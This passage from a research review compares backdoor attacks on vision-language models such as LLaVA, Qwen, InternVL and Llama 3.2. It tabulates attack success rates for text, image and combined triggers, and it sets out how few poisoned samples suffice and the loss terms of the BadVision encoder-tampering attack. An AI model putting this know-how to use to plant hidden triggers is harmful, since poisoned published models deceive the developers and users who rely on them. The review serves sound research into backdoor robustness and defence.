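The benchmark also includes text triggers of several words or a whole sentence. All three text triggers reached at least 97% on every goal except concept substitution, where they ranged from 18% to 78%. That goal is probably harder because the model has to change one word without altering the rest of the answer, and because the training data included ordinary answers about cars.

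The Blended trigger did worse on Qwen for every goal, by 22 to 64 points. Model size can't explain this. The two models have different encoders, connectors and language models, and the benchmark doesn't separate their effects. With the text trigger, the two models had almost identical results, so how much the model family seems to matter depends on which trigger is tested.

SIG was weak on both models. It scored 31.0% for jailbreaks on LLaVA, barely above the 28.2% that the same model scored without the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* attributes Blended's success to the large area it covers, but SIG also covers the whole picture, so area can't be the full explanation. The amount of poisoned data may also matter, since SIG reached about 93% on LLaVA-1.5 with 400 poisoned images in the *MTAttack* experiments.

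### Why text crowds out images

In *BackdoorVLM*, when poisoned samples contained both a text trigger and an image trigger, the models learned the backdoor almost entirely from the text. Across all combined attacks and goals, the image trigger alone never succeeded in more than 11.2% of cases.

A likely reason is that the text trigger is easier to learn and leaves little for the image trigger to do. If the model gives the attacker's answer with probability p, the loss on a poisoned sample is −log p, and its slope with respect to the model's score for that answer is

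−(1 − p)

Once the text trigger has raised p to 0.99, the training signal from that sample is only 1% of its maximum. The two triggers always appear together, so no sample penalises the model for ignoring the image.

Adding counterexamples with only one trigger changes this. The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for jailbreaks on LLaVA, with the text trigger alone and with both triggers. With the image trigger alone, the ASR was zero in every case. MABA, tested here in a simplified version, blends a pattern into important regions of the image and adds symbols to the text.

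| Attack | Text alone, no counterexamples | Both, no counterexamples | Text alone, with counterexamples | Both, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch and word | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| VL-Trojan | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 |
| MABA | 99.9 | 99.9 | 3.1 | 97.6 |

Without counterexamples, the three attacks look equally good. With them, the BadNets combination collapses, because LLaVA barely detects its random patch.

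The image trigger contributed somewhat more when the attack's goal concerned objects in the picture. For concept substitution on LLaVA, MABA's attack success rate (ASR) was 47.7% with the text trigger alone and 62.5% with both triggers.

Text triggers are not always stronger, though. Liang and colleagues' domain-shift study tested them on OpenFlamingo, whose language model stays frozen. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a trigger of six ordinary characters reached an ASR of only 4.78%, one of twelve characters reached 54.38%, and an optimised six-character string of special symbols exceeded 99%. In *BackdoorVLM*, a single word was enough, perhaps because the language model was trainable.

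### An 11B Llama and two 7B LLaVA models

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted text backdoors in models from several families. They fine-tuned each model on text-only samples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. They then tested the text triggers with no image and with a plain black image.

The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over four triggers, without an image and then with the black image.

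| Goal | Llama 3.2, 11B | LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral), 7B | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna), 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 → 80.6 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 98.1 |
| Negative answers | 99.9 → 16.6 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.5 |
| Jailbreak | 87.4 → 40.2 | 86.4 → 48.8 | 89.1 → 62.6 |

A fourth goal, the misclassification of film reviews, is less informative because the models often gave the target label without any trigger.

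Without an image, the larger Llama model was as vulnerable as the LLaVA models. Its backdoor weakened only when the text came with an image, most of all for negative answers. This drop isn't evidence that greater size alone makes a model resist backdoors, because a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored over 99% for both refusal and negative answers with the black image.

Llama 3.2 also differs from LLaVA in using cross-attention. The layers that process images in such a model probably do nothing when there is no image. If so, Llama learned its backdoor with those layers idle, and even a blank picture would change the language model's internal state in a way the training never covered. But the two families also have different language models and training histories, and one cross-attention model is not enough to isolate the cause.

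The choice of trigger also affected the attack success rate (ASR). When asked to describe real photographs, Llama had an ASR for refusal of 100% with two of the triggers, 71.5% with a third and 0% with the fourth. Both 7B LLaVA models had an ASR of 100% with all four.

Another experiment supports the idea that it matters how a model combines images and text. Wang and colleagues inserted the text trigger's features at a tenth of the positions in a black image's features and left the text clean. In the 14-billion-parameter InternVL-3, this raised the refusal rate for one backdoor from 16.0% to 93.5%, although no poisoned sample had contained an image. In Llama, the rate changed by at most 3.5 percentage points for any of the 16 combinations of goal and trigger. When images and words share one sequence, image features that resemble a text trigger can evidently activate a backdoor learned from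 text. Wang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a possible defence but note that it may reduce performance.

### Size within each family

The same experiments are also better for comparing model sizes, because they include several families at more than one size. The table shows how often the models gave negative answers with a black image, averaged over the four backdoors.

| Model | With the text trigger (%) | Without it (%) |
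|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) 7B | 99.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) 13B | 99.4 | 10.6 |
| InternVL-3 1B | 78.5 | 23.8 |
| InternVL-3 2B | 94.9 | 54.9 |
| InternVL-3 8B | 76.3 | 30.8 |
| InternVL-3 14B | 87.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 99.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 99.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 74.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 79.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 100 | 45.0 |

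With an image present, the trigger raised the rate of negative answers by only about three percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, compared with about 90 in the 7B version. The smaller model's backdoor had turned into a general tendency to answer negatively, with or without the trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) was slightly higher than the 7B version's, so ASR alone would make it seem more vulnerable.

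Model size has no consistent effect across families. The larger model had fewer false activations in both Qwen families but more in LLaVA and Gemma, and InternVL-3 shows no steady trend in either column. A black image is an unusual input, so false activations may be less common with ordinary pictures. The comparison mainly shows that reporting ASR without the corresponding rate on clean inputs can reverse the apparent effect of size.

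### Training on one image style and testing on another

Liang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still works when the attacker's images look different from the user's. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or realist style, poisoned 5% of them, and tested the fine-tuned models on ordinary photographs.

Their score, ASR-G, compares the ASR after training on redrawn images with the ASR after training on the originals:

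ASR-G = min(ASR with redrawn images ÷ ASR with original images, 1)

A score of 1 means that the change of style did not reduce the attack's effectiveness. The paper's printed formula seems to swap the two rates, since it would give a score of 1 to every attack that lost effectiveness, but the published values fit the version above.

A new attack, MABA, had an average score of 0.682, compared with 0.318 for BadNets. MABA places the trigger in important regions, but it also replaces the small patch of random noise with a pattern of yellow ovals, so better placement may not account for the whole gain.

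| Model | BadNets, expressionist | MABA, expressionist | BadNets, realist | MABA, realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Otter | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The paper's table appears to have the two style labels swapped, so the labels here follow its other results. The published averages omit BLIP-2's score for the realist style. With all six scores included, the averages are 0.27 and 0.61, and the gain is almost the same size.

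MABA did far better than BadNets on OpenFlamingo and Otter, but far worse on BLIP-2 in the expressionist style, a difference the average doesn't show. The agreement between OpenFlamingo and Otter is weaker evidence than it seems because the models are so similar. According to the *Supplementary Material of “Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models”*, they had the same image encoder and the same language model, MPT-1B. BLIP-2 had a larger image encoder and a larger language model, OPT-2.7B, but it also had a different connector, so its results can't be attributed to size.

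Because ASR-G is a ratio, it can be high even for a backdoor that barely works. An attack whose ASR falls from 2% to 1.9% would score 0.95. BLIP-2's score of 0.94 for BadNets might be an example, since Liang and colleagues found the model harder to poison. They don't give the underlying ASRs.

They suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because fine-tuning changes fewer of its parameters. They also tested a LLaVA model with about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with just over a billion in OpenFlamingo, and none of their attacks on it exceeded an ASR of 3.2%. The number of trainable parameters may therefore matter more than the total. It can't be the only factor, because other researchers have planted working backdoors in LLaVA-1.5's connector alone, though with half the samples poisoned.

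Liang and colleagues didn't vary the number of demonstrations, so their study is evidence about robustness to changes in the data, not about few-shot prompts.

### A small share of ordinary photographs

BadNets fails after training on redrawn images. To test whether this was due to a weakness of the patch, Liang and colleagues mixed original photographs into the training set. The *Supplementary Material* gives the resulting attack success rates for OpenFlamingo on COCO. Dual-Key combines a text trigger with an optimised image patch.

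| Share of redrawn images (%) | BadNets, expressionist (%) | BadNets, realist (%) | Dual-Key, realist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 98.58 | 91.30 | 91.20 |
| 90 | 92.63 | 85.96 | 60.02 |
| 98 | 87.56 | 44.50 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 7.68 | 14.32 | 39.94 |

Replacing 2% of the expressionist images with ordinary photographs raised BadNets' attack success rate from 7.68% to 87.56%. If the dataset had about 23,200 samples, as in the VL-Trojan experiments, 2% would be roughly 460 photographs, about 23 of which would carry the trigger.

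Maps of the regions that influenced the model suggest why. The backdoor trained on redrawn images worked on other redrawn images. On ordinary photographs, the patch still had some influence, but the rest of the picture had more. The model seems to have learned the patch together with the style, and a few ordinary photographs in the training data were enough for it to learn the patch separately. The Blended trigger, which changes every part of the picture, stayed above 97% at every mixture in both styles.

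Dual-Key's results are erratic. Its ASR on realist images was 1.24% with 2% ordinary photographs but 39.94% with none, a gap that is hard to explain by the data alone. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause, and they would also make comparisons of model sizes less reliable when each size is trained only once.

BadNets was more effective at a lower poisoning rate when the training set was larger. With 350,000 training samples, its ASR on COCO was 81.32% at a rate of 0.2% (700 poisoned samples). In the VL-Trojan experiments, it reached only 37.30% at 0.5% (116 samples). The datasets also differ in content, but the comparison agrees with the evidence from language models that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training set.

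### A backdoor inside the encoder

All of these attacks either leave the image encoder clean or train it along with the rest of the model. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, considered an attacker who tampers with an encoder and publishes it for other developers to use. Their attack, BadVision, changes the encoder but not the language model or the connector.

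Let E be the clean encoder, E′ the tampered one, x an ordinary image, x̂ the same image with a faint noise pattern as the trigger, and x* a target image. The attacker trains E′ to minimise a weighted sum that includes

−average of cos(E′(x̂), E(x*)) and −average of cos(E′(x), E(x))

Minimising the first expression gives every triggered image nearly the same features as the target, and minimising the second keeps the features of clean images unchanged. A third term trains the encoder to ignore noise patterns other than the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

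BadVision's feature separation moves triggered images to a part of the feature space that the language model can already interpret, whereas VL-Trojan's moves them to an unusual part. If the target image shows a cat on a carpet, the language model describes a cat on a carpet, as it would for the real picture. The model doesn't have to learn a new association, so its size should make little difference.

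Consistent with this, LLaVA-1.5-7B described the target for 100% of 2,000 triggered photographs. Liu and Zhang put the same encoder into the 13B version, without further backdoor training, and again measured 100%. The same backdoor thus worked unchanged in both model sizes, unlike backdoors planted through fine-tuning data. Two perfect scores can't rule out a small effect of model size, but the mechanism gives little reason to expect one.

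Moving the features towards the target isn't always enough for an attack to succeed. Liu and Zhang compared BadVision with ordinary adversarial noise on a clean encoder and with BadEncoder, an older attack that uses a white patch. The table shows how similar the triggered features were to the target's and the resulting ASR on COCO.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: similarity | LLaVA-1.5: ASR (%) | MiniGPT-4: similarity | MiniGPT-4: ASR (%) |
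|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 0.548 | 21 | 0.542 | 3 |
| BadEncoder | 0.588 | 2 | 0.722 | 99 |
| BadVision | 0.850 | 100 | 0.759 | 99 |

On LLaVA-1.5, BadEncoder produced features slightly closer to the target than adversarial noise did, but it succeeded far less often. It also badly distorted the encoder's features for clean images, and the model described one triggered picture as a large, dark area. Apparently, the attack also needs to produce features that the language model can interpret. The two models use different encoders, so the same attack could fail on one and succeed on the other for reasons unrelated to the language model.

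Liu and Zhang also ran two poisoning attacks on both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. An adapted version of ImgTrojan, with a patch as the trigger, fell from 86.3% on the 7B model to 65.7% on the 13B model. Shadowcast, which alters images so that the model confuses one concept with another, rose from 86.0% to 88.0% when tested on pictures of dogs. With 2,000 test images, the choice of images cannot explain the 20-point fall, but differences between training runs could. The larger model size was associated with a large drop for ImgTrojan and almost none for the other attacks, so a size effect found with one trigger may not apply to another.

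### Where the model stores the backdoor

The effect of language-model size may depend on whether the backdoor is in the language model at all. *BackdoorVLM* trains one part of LLaVA-1.5 at a time, with a BadNets patch and a poisoning rate of 5%. For targeted refusal, the ASR was 99.8% when only the encoder was trained and 99.6% when only the language model was. Training the encoder was much more effective for the perceptual hijack (85.6% against 45.7%), while training the language model was more effective for concept substitution (64.0% against 41.4%).

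This pattern makes sense because a larger language model has more scope to help or hinder an attack that changes the text it writes, such as replacing one word in an otherwise normal answer. Making every picture look like the Mona Lisa instead changes how the model interprets images.

Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of their *ImgTrojan* jailbreak attack mainly to the language model, not the connector. An attacker with access to a VLM's weights could also plant a backdoor by editing them directly, so explanations based on how models learn from poisoned data don't cover every backdoor.
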